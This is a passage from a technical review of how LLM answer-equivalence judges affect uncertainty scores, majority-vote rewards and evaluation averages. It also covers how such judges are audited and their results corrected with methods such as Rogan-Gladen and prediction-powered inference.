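More samples therefore reduce chance errors but can't correct the result when the favoured answer is wrong. Increasing the number of samples from 33 to 129 lowers the chance of a wrong majority from about 12% to 1% if ρ is 0.6, but raises it from about 88% to 99% if ρ is 0.4.

A consistent matching error can have the same effect as the model's most common answer being wrong. Suppose the model writes the right answer as "1/2" 25% of the time and as "0.5" 20% of the time, and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the judge never matches the two forms, the wrong answer forms the largest group in the long run, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

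Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, checked the rewards against reference answers during training. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on 370 mathematics problems:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 69,295 | 27,737 |
| Not rewarded | 1,084 | 20,284 |

About 24% of the rewards were incorrect, and 96% of those errors rewarded wrong answers. Shen and colleagues do not count matching errors separately, but their figures give some idea of how common such errors could be.

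If the label is right, a right answer can go unrewarded only because of a missed match. The audit therefore found at most 1,084 missed matches among 70,379 right answers, or 1.5%. The true number could be higher if the same rule both grouped the answers and compared them with the reference, because a right answer in an unusual form could fail both comparisons and be counted as a wrong answer that correctly received no reward.

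The 27,737 apparent rewards for wrong answers could come from wrong majorities, false matches with right majorities, or right answers that the scoring rule failed to match with the reference. The researchers knew that their rule had trouble with some intervals, units, equations and number bases, and left those cases uncorrected. But even if the rule misjudged all 320 answers to each problem it failed on, it would have had to fail on at least 43 of the 370 problems to explain half of the apparent errors. Wrong majorities are a more likely explanation for most of the errors.

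Shen and colleagues used problems with known answers to train a separate model that checked the majority answer before it was rewarded. In the Llama experiment, this raised the share of correct rewards from 75.7% to 96.1%. The number of correct answers that went unrewarded also rose, from 1,084 to 2,383, because the checking model sometimes rejected a correct majority answer or made no choice.

Mehrish and Vascon found that training on majority labels still raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and question sets. One reason is what *TTRL* calls a "lucky hit". Even if the label is wrong, any wrong answer that differs from it correctly receives no reward. This applies to the five scattered answers in the third row of the 20-answer example.

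Lucky hits are less common when wrong answers coincide. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and applied the agreement-rate formula to the wrong answers alone to measure how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. This rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of math problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

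Missed matches between differently written answers can't explain the whole pattern, because the rate also rose on multiple-choice questions. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. That left fewer chances for a wrong majority, although the remaining wrong answers were more likely to agree.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common in the next samples, which increases its majority. If the judge fails to match equivalent correct answers, this can start the same loop on a question where the correct answer was originally ahead. Correcting the judge later might not undo the damage, because by then the model could actually be giving the wrong answer most often.

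### Consistently wrong answers

Even a perfect equivalence judge can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer medical licensing exam questions eight times each. The eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%).

At that rate, 107 of the 800 stable questions in the escalation example would have wrong answers, and a perfect judge would escalate none of them. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 would escalate about 20 of them, but only because it fails to match equivalent answers. Escalating as many stable questions at random as this judge does would work equally well.

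The problem can be much worse on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The science questions were multiple-choice, so the high agreement did not come from a judge merging different answers. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, so the exact rate may not hold for current ones.

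Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples with errors that varied. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The low figures follow largely from how the researchers selected the errors, since a right answer can hardly have lower entropy than a wrong answer repeated in every sample.

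They also found that varying errors became rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. They used an entailment model to identify repeated errors, so missed matches probably made these errors look rarer than they were. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and independent errors would detect 15 matches in a row only 46% of the time.

Questions based on popular misconceptions are a natural source of repeated errors. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit such misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60. The researchers explain that models confidently give wrong answers to these questions, so the variation in their output reflects what they have learned to say rather than whether it is true.

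Classifiers that use the models' internal states did much better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94. But they need labelled examples, and those trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets.

Comparing different models can also reveal some errors that one model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so agreement between models is not independent confirmation either.

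Wang, Wang and Yang instead tested unanimous answers by having their system search for evidence against them and ask the model again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for right ones. They combined this test with a check of whether the reasons behind the eight answers supported one another. When the system used both to decide whether to give a unanimous answer or abstain, it answered 55% of the questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. If it had answered them all, 13.4% would have been wrong.

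## Scores that avoid a yes-or-no equivalence decision

Most equivalence judges compute a similarity score, such as the probability that one answer implies the other, and then convert it into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, two answers that score 0.51 count as having the same meaning, but at 0.49 they would count as different. Several methods skip the conversion and compute uncertainty from the scores themselves. This removes the jump at the threshold, but the scores can still be wrong.

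### Two answers with a similarity of 0.8

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, start from a matrix of similarities between all the sampled answers, called a kernel. They scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, find its eigenvalues and take their entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the scaled matrix has 1/2 in both diagonal cells and s/2 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, or 0.9 and 0.1 when s is 0.8:

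H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325 nats

With a yes-or-no judge, the entropy is 0 if the judge matches the two answers and 0.693 if it does not. Raising the similarity s from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the kernel entropy only from 0.568 to 0.557.

The eigenvalues replace the group shares. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the matches are transitive, the eigenvalues equal the group shares, and the result is ordinary semantic entropy.

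Raw similarities can also produce a negative eigenvalue, which has no logarithm. This happens, for example, if "1998" has a similarity of 1 to both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", while the two dates have a similarity of 0 to each other. Nikitin and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and calculating how heat would spread through the network in a time t. The result, called a heat kernel, never has negative eigenvalues.

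However, their best-performing version still relies on hard decisions. An entailment model labels each ordered pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, which score 1, 0.5 and 0, and the link strength between two answers is the sum of the scores in both directions. With t = 0.3, the default that McCabe and Huang use, ten answers that all imply one another have an entropy of 0.15. If the model wrongly labels every pair between one answer and the other nine as neutral, the entropy rises to 0.33. If it labels those pairs as contradictions, the entropy rises to 0.53. Ordinary semantic entropy rises by 0.325 in either case, so the kernel roughly halves the effect of the neutral labels and slightly increases the effect of the contradiction labels.

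An older score counts meanings without requiring a whole number. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, average the entailment probabilities in the two directions to get a similarity matrix W. If D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums and λ₁, λ₂, ... are the eigenvalues of I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), then

number of meanings = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

This is the eigenvalue count used in the hybrid estimate described earlier. It equals the number of groups when the similarities are yes-or-no and perfectly consistent. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, it is 1.11. Lin and colleagues also test a simpler score, one minus the average similarity, which is the graded counterpart of the agreement rate.

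### Nearest neighbours and embeddings

Nguyen and colleagues, who found that longer answers fall into more groups, wanted a score that still varies when every answer is in a group of its own. Discrete semantic entropy is then always ln n, however close the answers are. Their nearest-neighbour entropy takes any similarity function f and a scale τ:

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp[f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ]

The exponential gives most weight to the answers closest to aᵢ, so one unusual answer has less effect than it would on a plain average. With τ = 1 and each answer's similarity to itself set to 1, two answers score −1.31 if their similarity to each other is 0, −1.60 if it is 0.8 and −1.69 if it is 1. Only the order of these scores matters. The similarity can come from word overlap, an entailment model or embeddings.

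Methods based on embeddings often still group answers but let an answer belong partly to several groups. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) divides each answer among the groups according to its similarity to their centres. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also use partial membership. They warn that embeddings can rate related but factually inconsistent statements as very similar, so they take the geometric mean of an embedding similarity and an entailment score. This helps with contradictions, but if two equivalent answers have an embedding similarity of 0.90 and an entailment score of 0.29, their combined similarity is still only 0.51.

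*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) returns to hard groups. The method embeds each answer together with the question and tries different numbers of groups, each built around an actual answer. It rejects any grouping that contains a loose group and chooses among the rest by how compact and well separated the groups are. It computes entropy from the groups' probabilities, so it needs the model's word probabilities.

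The method's search starts at two groups, and it puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical. A model that answers both "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" therefore never gets an entropy of zero, even though the two answers mean the same. This missed match is built into the procedure, but it may do little harm to AUROC if models vary their wording more when they are wrong.

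### When one answer implies another

A single similarity does not record which of two answers is more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use the direction of entailment as well. Their score, Logical Graph Uncertainty, works as follows:

1. The program groups answers that imply each other, as in semantic entropy.
2. It draws an arrow from each specific group to every more general group that it implies.
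3. It keeps the groups that no other group implies, and adds to each one's share the shares of all the groups it implies.
4. It rescales these totals to add up to 1, takes their entropy, and multiplies it by 1 plus the fraction of the remaining pairs that contradict each other.

If a model answers "1998" six times and "1 October 1998" four times, all the support goes to the full date and the score is 0. This would remove the false alarm in the BSkyB example. If the model instead answers "1998" four times and gives two conflicting dates three times each, each date gets half the support. The entropy is 0.69, and the contradiction doubles it to 1.39.

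Logical Graph Uncertainty can still count two answers as agreeing when the judge misses the implication in only one direction. If the judge detects that "The capital of Australia is Canberra" implies "Canberra" but not the reverse, semantic entropy separates the two answers, whereas Logical Graph Uncertainty adds their support together. However, a single error can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times, and the judge wrongly labels "Sydney" as implying "Canberra". Logical Graph Uncertainty then counts all ten answers as support for Sydney and gives an uncertainty score of 0. Semantic entropy would merge the answers only if the judge made the mistake in both directions.

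Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, divide the support of a vague answer instead. They ask for whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial". Suppose the model gives George VI a probability of 0.5, and "Queen Elizabeth II", "Queen Elizabeth" and "Edward VIII" 0.1 each, which leaves 0.2 for answers that did not appear in the sample. The method gives half of the "Queen Elizabeth" probability to Elizabeth II and half to any other Queen Elizabeth. It then spreads the unseen 0.2 equally over five possibilities, the fifth being everyone else:

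| Meaning | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.5 + 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.05 + 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Edward VIII | 0.1 + 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Anyone else | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The entropy is 1.27 nats. If all the observed probabilities were half as large, leaving 0.6 of the probability unseen, it would be 1.52. Semantic entropy would be 1.07 in both cases because it rescales the observed probabilities to add up to 1.

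These methods still have to decide how much detail matters. Take nine answers of "1998" and one of "1 October 1998", with the shares of answers as probabilities and nothing unseen:

| Score | What the nine vague answers support | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict semantic entropy | A meaning of their own | 0.33 |
| Logical Graph Uncertainty | 1 October | 0 |
| Evidential semantic entropy | Half 1 October, half other dates in 1998 | 0.69 |

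The value of 0 is right if the user asked for the year, because the model is consistent about it, but badly misleading if the user asked for the exact date, because only one answer in ten gave the date.

### Measured gains

The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy followed by that of the new score in the same experiment:

| New score | Answering model | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
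|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, Nikitin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| Embedding groups, Raveendran and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.784 → 0.801 | 0.785 → 0.778 | 0.775 → 0.785 |
| Logical graph, Dong and colleagues | Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.824 → 0.849 | 0.667 → 0.714 | 0.681 → 0.752 |
| Evidential, Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.817 → 0.832 | 0.776 → 0.773 | 0.755 → 0.775 |

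Most of the gains are small compared with the reported margins of error, which are roughly 0.02 to 0.05 for each figure. The answering models in the table also date from 2023.

Later tests have mostly not reproduced the kernel's early advantage. Raveendran and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct on five question sets, and the kernel scored below semantic entropy in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set. Nguyen and colleagues found that the kernel's text-only version did worse than discrete semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B, while their own nearest-neighbour score beat both on average over five question sets.

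Raveendran and colleagues report the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings. But they tuned two thresholds separately in each setting to maximize AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong.

The logical graph's advantage over semantic entropy tended to be larger where more questions had a pair of answers in which one implied the other but not the reverse. On average, 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions had such a pair. Some of these pairs are probably equivalent answers for which the entailment model detected the implication in only one direction. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that errors by this model carry over into the graph.

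Part of the evidential method's gain seems to come from the unseen answers. With Llama 2 7B, the unseen probability alone scored slightly higher than the full method on Natural Questions and on a set of arithmetic problems, but with Falcon 40B Instruct it scored lower on all four question sets. The method suits only short answers, because long ones have such low probabilities that nearly everything counts as unseen.

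Graded scores also avoid groups that depend on the order of the answers, but this advantage may matter little for short answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, with five samples per question, the standard grouping rule put two answers that did not imply each other in the same group only about once in every 80 to 170 questions.

### A better score or a better judge

In 2023, Lin and colleagues noticed that the choice of similarity measure affected their results more than the choice of score. Hoche and colleagues tested this by changing the two separately. They trained a small model to embed an answer together with its question, so that right answers to the same question lie close together and far from wrong ones. They then computed existing scores from the model's similarities, using 20 sampled answers per question, on 18 combinations of answering model and question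 set, half of which involved questions about images.

| Score | Mean AUROC with the original entailment model | Mean AUROC with the new similarity model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (hard groups) | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |

Replacing hard groups with a kernel raised the AUROC by 0.067 with the old similarity model and by 0.030 with the new one. With hard groups, replacing the old model with the new one raised it by 0.116. Hard groups with the new model therefore had a higher AUROC than the kernel with the old one.

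The size of the improvement may not carry over to other settings. Semantic entropy with the original judge scored only 0.577 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 in the studies above, so that judge had unusual trouble with these answers. The training also never contrasted two different wrong answers, so it is unclear how well the new model separates, for example, Sydney from Melbourne. Although the kernel improved ranking, its calibration error rose on four of the six question sets.

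### Bias without a wrong decision

The formula for observed agreement has a graded version. If truly same pairs have an average similarity of m₁ and truly different pairs m₀, then

average similarity = m₁·A + m₀(1 − A)

Here m₁ replaces Se and m₀ replaces 1 − Sp. Averaging reduces the noise from pairs near a threshold, but it does not correct a similarity model that consistently scores some pairs too high or too low. *Position* (2026) argues that uncertainty scores of this kind are a form of clustering and describes the eigenvalue count as implicit clustering.

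Hoche and colleagues measured how large such errors can be. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general embedding model still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91. In the two-answer kernel, that produces an entropy of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.69. Entailment models gave pairs of one short and one long answer an average score of 0.29, which produces an entropy of 0.65 instead of the correct 0.

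A threshold can remove errors that a graded score keeps. Suppose a similarity model scores every pair of answers with the same meaning at 0.6 and every pair with different meanings at 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 then classifies every pair correctly, and the entropy is 0 for ten answers with one meaning and 0.69 for ten split evenly between two meanings. If the same similarities go straight into a kernel, the values are 1.44 and 1.64, so a model whose answers all agree looks very unsure, and the gap between the two cases shrinks by nearly three-quarters.

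Graded errors are also harder to audit. A reviewer can mark a judge wrong for separating "Canberra" from "It's Canberra", but no similarity score for "1998" and "1 October 1998" is obviously right. Raveendran and colleagues object that kernel language entropy can indicate that answers are diverse without showing which groups exist or which answer represents each. People can still label pairs as same or different and compare the average similarity of "same" pairs with that of "different" pairs, but this brings back the yes-or-no decision the method was meant to avoid.

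### The case against strict equivalence

Supporters of graded scores can reply that a yes-or-no decision misrepresents meaning, because two answers can partly overlap. In an example from Lin and colleagues, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different answers to "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" In 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers to when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl, because the final of the 2017 season took place in February 2018. Nikitin and colleagues point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". On this view, many conflicts between pairwise verdicts arise because the program forces partly overlapping meanings into separate groups, not because the judge made errors.

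The argument is strong for vague and partial answers, but similar answers are not always compatible. "Granny smith" and "apple" can both be right. The protein variants KRAS G12C and G12D are at least as closely related, but the drug sotorasib targets only G12C, so a model that names both gives conflicting answers. Nikitin and colleagues let their kernel measure relatedness broadly enough to include opposites, so a model that alternated between "hot" and "cold" could get a low entropy. In their illustration, a model that names both Kolmogorov and Laplace counts as fairly confident, which is reasonable only if the question accepts either name.

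Methods based on implication handle this distinction better because they can treat "1998" as compatible with "1 October 1998" and still count two different dates as a conflict. But they depend on the entailment model to detect the conflict, and Dong and colleagues found that its contradiction labels were the same in both directions only 92.8% of the time.

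## Auditing the judge and correcting averages

An audit compares a sample of a judge's verdicts with human ones to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers can use these estimates to correct an average, such as the mean agreement rate over a thousand questions. In a survey by Ilia and Aziz, only 14 of the 61 papers that used an automatic judge of correctness checked it against human verdicts.

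### Which pairs to check

Nobody knows which pairs truly match before reading them, and a random sample may contain very few matches or very few non-matches. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) notes that when two databases each list the same n people once, there are n − 1 non-matches for every match. It proposes sampling some pairs more heavily than others and correcting for this with weights. Although matches are scarce in databases, non-matches are scarce when a model usually repeats itself.

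The auditor does know the judge's verdicts and can sample by verdict. Suppose 1,000 questions with ten answers each give 45,000 pairs. A filter skips 2,000 of them, which therefore count as different, and the judge compares the rest. People then label 200 pairs of each kind:

| Pairs | Total | Truly same, of 200 labelled | Estimated truly same | Estimated truly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge called them the same | 36,000 | 196 | 35,280 | 720 |
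| Judge called them different | 7,000 | 40 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| Filter skipped them | 2,000 | 30 | 300 | 1,700 |

Each labelled pair stands for 180 pairs in the first row, 35 in the second and 10 in the third. With these weights, sensitivity is 35,280/36,980 ≈ 0.95 and specificity is 7,300/8,020 ≈ 0.91. An auditor who pooled the 600 labels without weights would get 0.74 and 0.99, and conclude that a fairly lenient judge was very strict.

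The specificity is still uncertain because it depends on just four false matches. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5%, so specificity could be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.96. More labels would help most in the first row.

Near misses need their own sample, because if they make up 5% of the truly different pairs, as in the earlier escalation example, a random sample of 200 such pairs will contain only about ten. A program can find candidates by looking for pairs of answers that differ in one digit, name or unit. Near misses get their own weight in the average, but their error rate should also be reported separately, since the average hides it.

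Sampling whole questions can take less work than sampling single pairs. Someone who sorts a question's ten answers by meaning labels all 45 pairs after reading ten texts. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022), which deals with patent records, derives estimates for audits that sample single records, whole true clusters or whole blocks, and a question is like a block. But one odd answer can cause errors in several pairs. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 45 pairs give only as much information as 45/(1 + 44 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6 independent ones, so the confidence interval should treat questions, not pairs, as the units.

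The audit also has to check the same thing the score uses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), an audit of a judge that monitored transaction agents, warns against correcting a rate per conversational turn with a sensitivity measured per type of failure. Similarly, if a score depends on the finished groups, auditing the raw verdicts gives the wrong error rates for that score.

### How many labels, and what to do when people disagree

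For an error rate measured on m independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly ±1.96 √[q(1 − q)/m], where q is the sensitivity or specificity. The number of pairs needed rises quickly with the precision:

| Margin | Truly same pairs needed if Se is 0.95 | Truly different pairs needed if Sp is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.03 | 203 | 84 |
| ±0.02 | 456 | 188 |
| ±0.01 | 1,825 | 753 |

If only a tenth of the pairs truly differ, a random sample needs about 1,880 pairs to include 188 that differ. The formula is also unreliable when it predicts only one or two errors, as it does for the 84 pairs in the first row.

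People don't always agree on whether two answers mean the same thing. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers as right or wrong, and the two people's agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz therefore did not treat the human labels as certain. Their statistical model jointly estimates the probability that each answer is right and the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

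A simpler approach is to compute the error rates twice, counting the pairs that raters disagree about first as the same and then as different. Suppose two raters agree that 190 pairs are the same and another 190 are different. The judge matched 182 of the first group and separated 187 of the second. The raters disagree about ten more pairs, of which the judge matched four. If those ten count as the same, sensitivity is 0.93 and specificity is 0.98. If they count as different, the values are 0.96 and 0.97. A wide gap between the two sets of rates would suggest that the instructions leave the required level of detail unclear.

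Raters should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

### Tests from record linkage

Researchers who link medical records often can't have people check the links, because privacy rules restrict access to names and addresses. They have developed several other ways to detect linking errors, and most of these can also detect errors in judging whether two answers mean the same.

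The most informative method uses a gold-standard subset, a set of records whose true matches are known from another source. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, tested a program that linked babies' hospital records in England to their mothers'. For 72,817 babies from 15 maternity units, another data source contained the national health numbers of both mother and baby. Of the babies it linked, the program matched 0.9% to the wrong mother, and it left 0.4% of all babies unlinked. The errors were unevenly spread, with twins and other multiple births making up 2.7% of the correct links but 19.7% of the false ones.

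For answers, a gold standard could come from questions with numerical answers. A program would compare the values, while the equivalence judge would see only the full sentences. Such a subset may be too easy, just as Harron and colleagues suspect that their 15 units kept slightly better records than the average hospital.

Negative controls are records that should never match, such as records of people known to be alive compared with a register of deaths. Any link between them is a false match. To make negative controls for answers, a researcher can copy an answer and change its key fact, for example from Canberra to Sydney. Pairs of answers to different questions would be far too easy to tell apart. Negative controls can't detect missed matches, so the researcher also needs positive controls, which here are rewordings that are certain to preserve the meaning. Doidge and Harron note that positive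 controls are generally harder to find.

Some false links can be detected because they imply something implausible, such as one patient staying in two hospitals at once. Two different full dates in the same group of answers are a similar sign of a false match. Doidge and Harron call such links the "tip of the iceberg", but counting them can sometimes help estimate the total number of false matches. If 30% of all possible false matches would produce an obvious clash of dates or numbers, and a program finds 12 clashes, the estimated total is 12/0.3 = 40. This assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a false match whether or not it would produce an obvious clash. The method also fails if someone has already removed the implausible links, as data providers often do. A rule that stops the program from grouping different dates would remove the same evidence.

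The last test requires no labels at all. The researcher changes how strict the matching is and checks whether the conclusions change. Harron and colleagues compared three versions of their program with the gold standard:

| | Gold standard | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Exact agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies left unlinked | – | 0.4% | 10.7% | 51.5% |
| False matches among links | – | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
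| Share of preterm births | 7.65% | 7.64% | 7.31% | 7.43% |
| Odds ratio for delivery risks, Black and White mothers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The share of preterm births hardly changed. But exact agreement, the version with the fewest false matches, gave the most misleading result. It made Black mothers seem to have significantly fewer delivery risks than White mothers, although the gold standard showed no difference. Black mothers and mothers with delivery risks were both harder to link, and the analysis left out everyone who wasn't linked.

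A researcher comparing two confidence methods could repeat the comparison with entailment thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the winner changes, the result depends on the judge's threshold. Getting the same winner each time doesn't rule out an error shared by all three settings.

### Inverting the error formula

The earlier formula for observed agreement is a straight line in the true rate A, so a researcher can invert it. Subtracting the false-match rate, 1 − Sp, and dividing by the slope, Se + Sp − 1, gives

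A = (observed agreement + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening tests. If the observed agreement is 0.81 and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected value is (0.81 − 0.02)/0.93 ≈ 0.849.

The slope, known as Youden's J, determines how well this works. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.02 becomes 0.022 if J is 0.93, 0.033 if J is 0.6 and 0.10 if J is 0.2. At J = 0, the judge matches truly different pairs as often as truly same ones, so its verdicts contain no information to recover. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance when Se and Sp are themselves estimates:

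variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − A)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + A²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²

Here p is the observed agreement among n judged pairs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly different and truly same pairs in the audit. Judging more pairs shrinks only the first term, so beyond some point only more human labels help.

The formula also shows how to divide the labels between truly same and truly different pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten pairs of each kind first, then choosing m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]. In the example, this assigns 174 of 200 labels to same pairs and 26 to different ones, which gives a margin of error of ±0.031, compared with ±0.039 for an even split. A random sample would contain nearly the same mix, so there is no point in balancing the two kinds here.

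Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations where the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. They varied the true rate from 0 to 1. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the judge's raw average almost never did, except near the few rates where the two kinds of error cancel.

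A valid interval can still be too wide to justify using the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two responses is better, was accurate enough. Judging whether two answers mean the same is usually easier than judging which is better, so equivalence judges are more likely to be accurate enough.

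With few labels, the correction can give impossible results. In the recommender audit, the specificity for one film catalogue depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* describes a different problem, in which the judge reported no failures. Its sensitivity was only about 0.2, so a batch without failures would look the same as one whose failures it had all missed.

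### Adding a human correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its error rates. On a random sample of pairs labelled by people, it subtracts the judge's average from the human average, then adds the difference to the judge's average over all pairs. Suppose the judge's agreement rate over all pairs is 0.81. In a sample of 200 pairs, people call 171 the same and the judge calls 163 the same. The difference is 8/200 = 0.04, so the corrected estimate is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85.

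A refined version, PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ·(judge's average on the other pairs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The program chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, no other method of this general type is more precise in large samples. They also prove that even the ordinary version has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect.

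Their variance formulas give these 95% margins for a true agreement of 0.85, with 200 randomly chosen labels and an unlimited number of judged pairs:

| Judge | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Se 0.95, Sp 0.98 | ±0.049 | ±0.031 | ±0.029 | ±0.026 |
| Se 0.80, Sp 0.80 | ±0.049 | ±0.092 | ±0.059 | ±0.044 |
| Se 0.60, Sp 0.60 | ±0.049 | ±0.34 | ±0.079 | ±0.049 |

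The choice of correction hardly matters unless the judge is poor. In that case, Rogan-Gladen is useless, while PPI++ does no worse than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 2,000 items, where Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when Se and Sp were both 0.6. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 labels per comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30. Those from Rogan-Gladen averaged 0.76 to 0.96, and an interval 0.96 wide gives almost no information about a rate that must lie between 0 and 1.

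Another advantage of prediction-powered inference is that it works for any average, including average entropy. Rogan-Gladen requires a linear relationship between true and observed values, which holds for agreement but not for entropy. With prediction-powered inference, people can group the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and compute the entropy for each. If entropy on those questions averages 0.48 with their groups and 0.60 with the judge's, the researcher subtracts 0.12 from the judge's average over all questions. The result is still biased downward when there are few answers per question.

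Rogan-Gladen is safer when the labels come from a different set of questions. Suppose a judge with the error rates in the first row was audited on easy questions with a true agreement of 0.90. Its observed agreement was 0.857, so the human correction is +0.043. On harder questions with a true agreement of 0.40, its observed agreement is 0.392. Adding 0.043 gives 0.435, which is too high, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 0.40. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that changed only the share of positive cases and kept the judge's error rates fixed.

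Very small audits are risky with either method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

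### Error rates from another model

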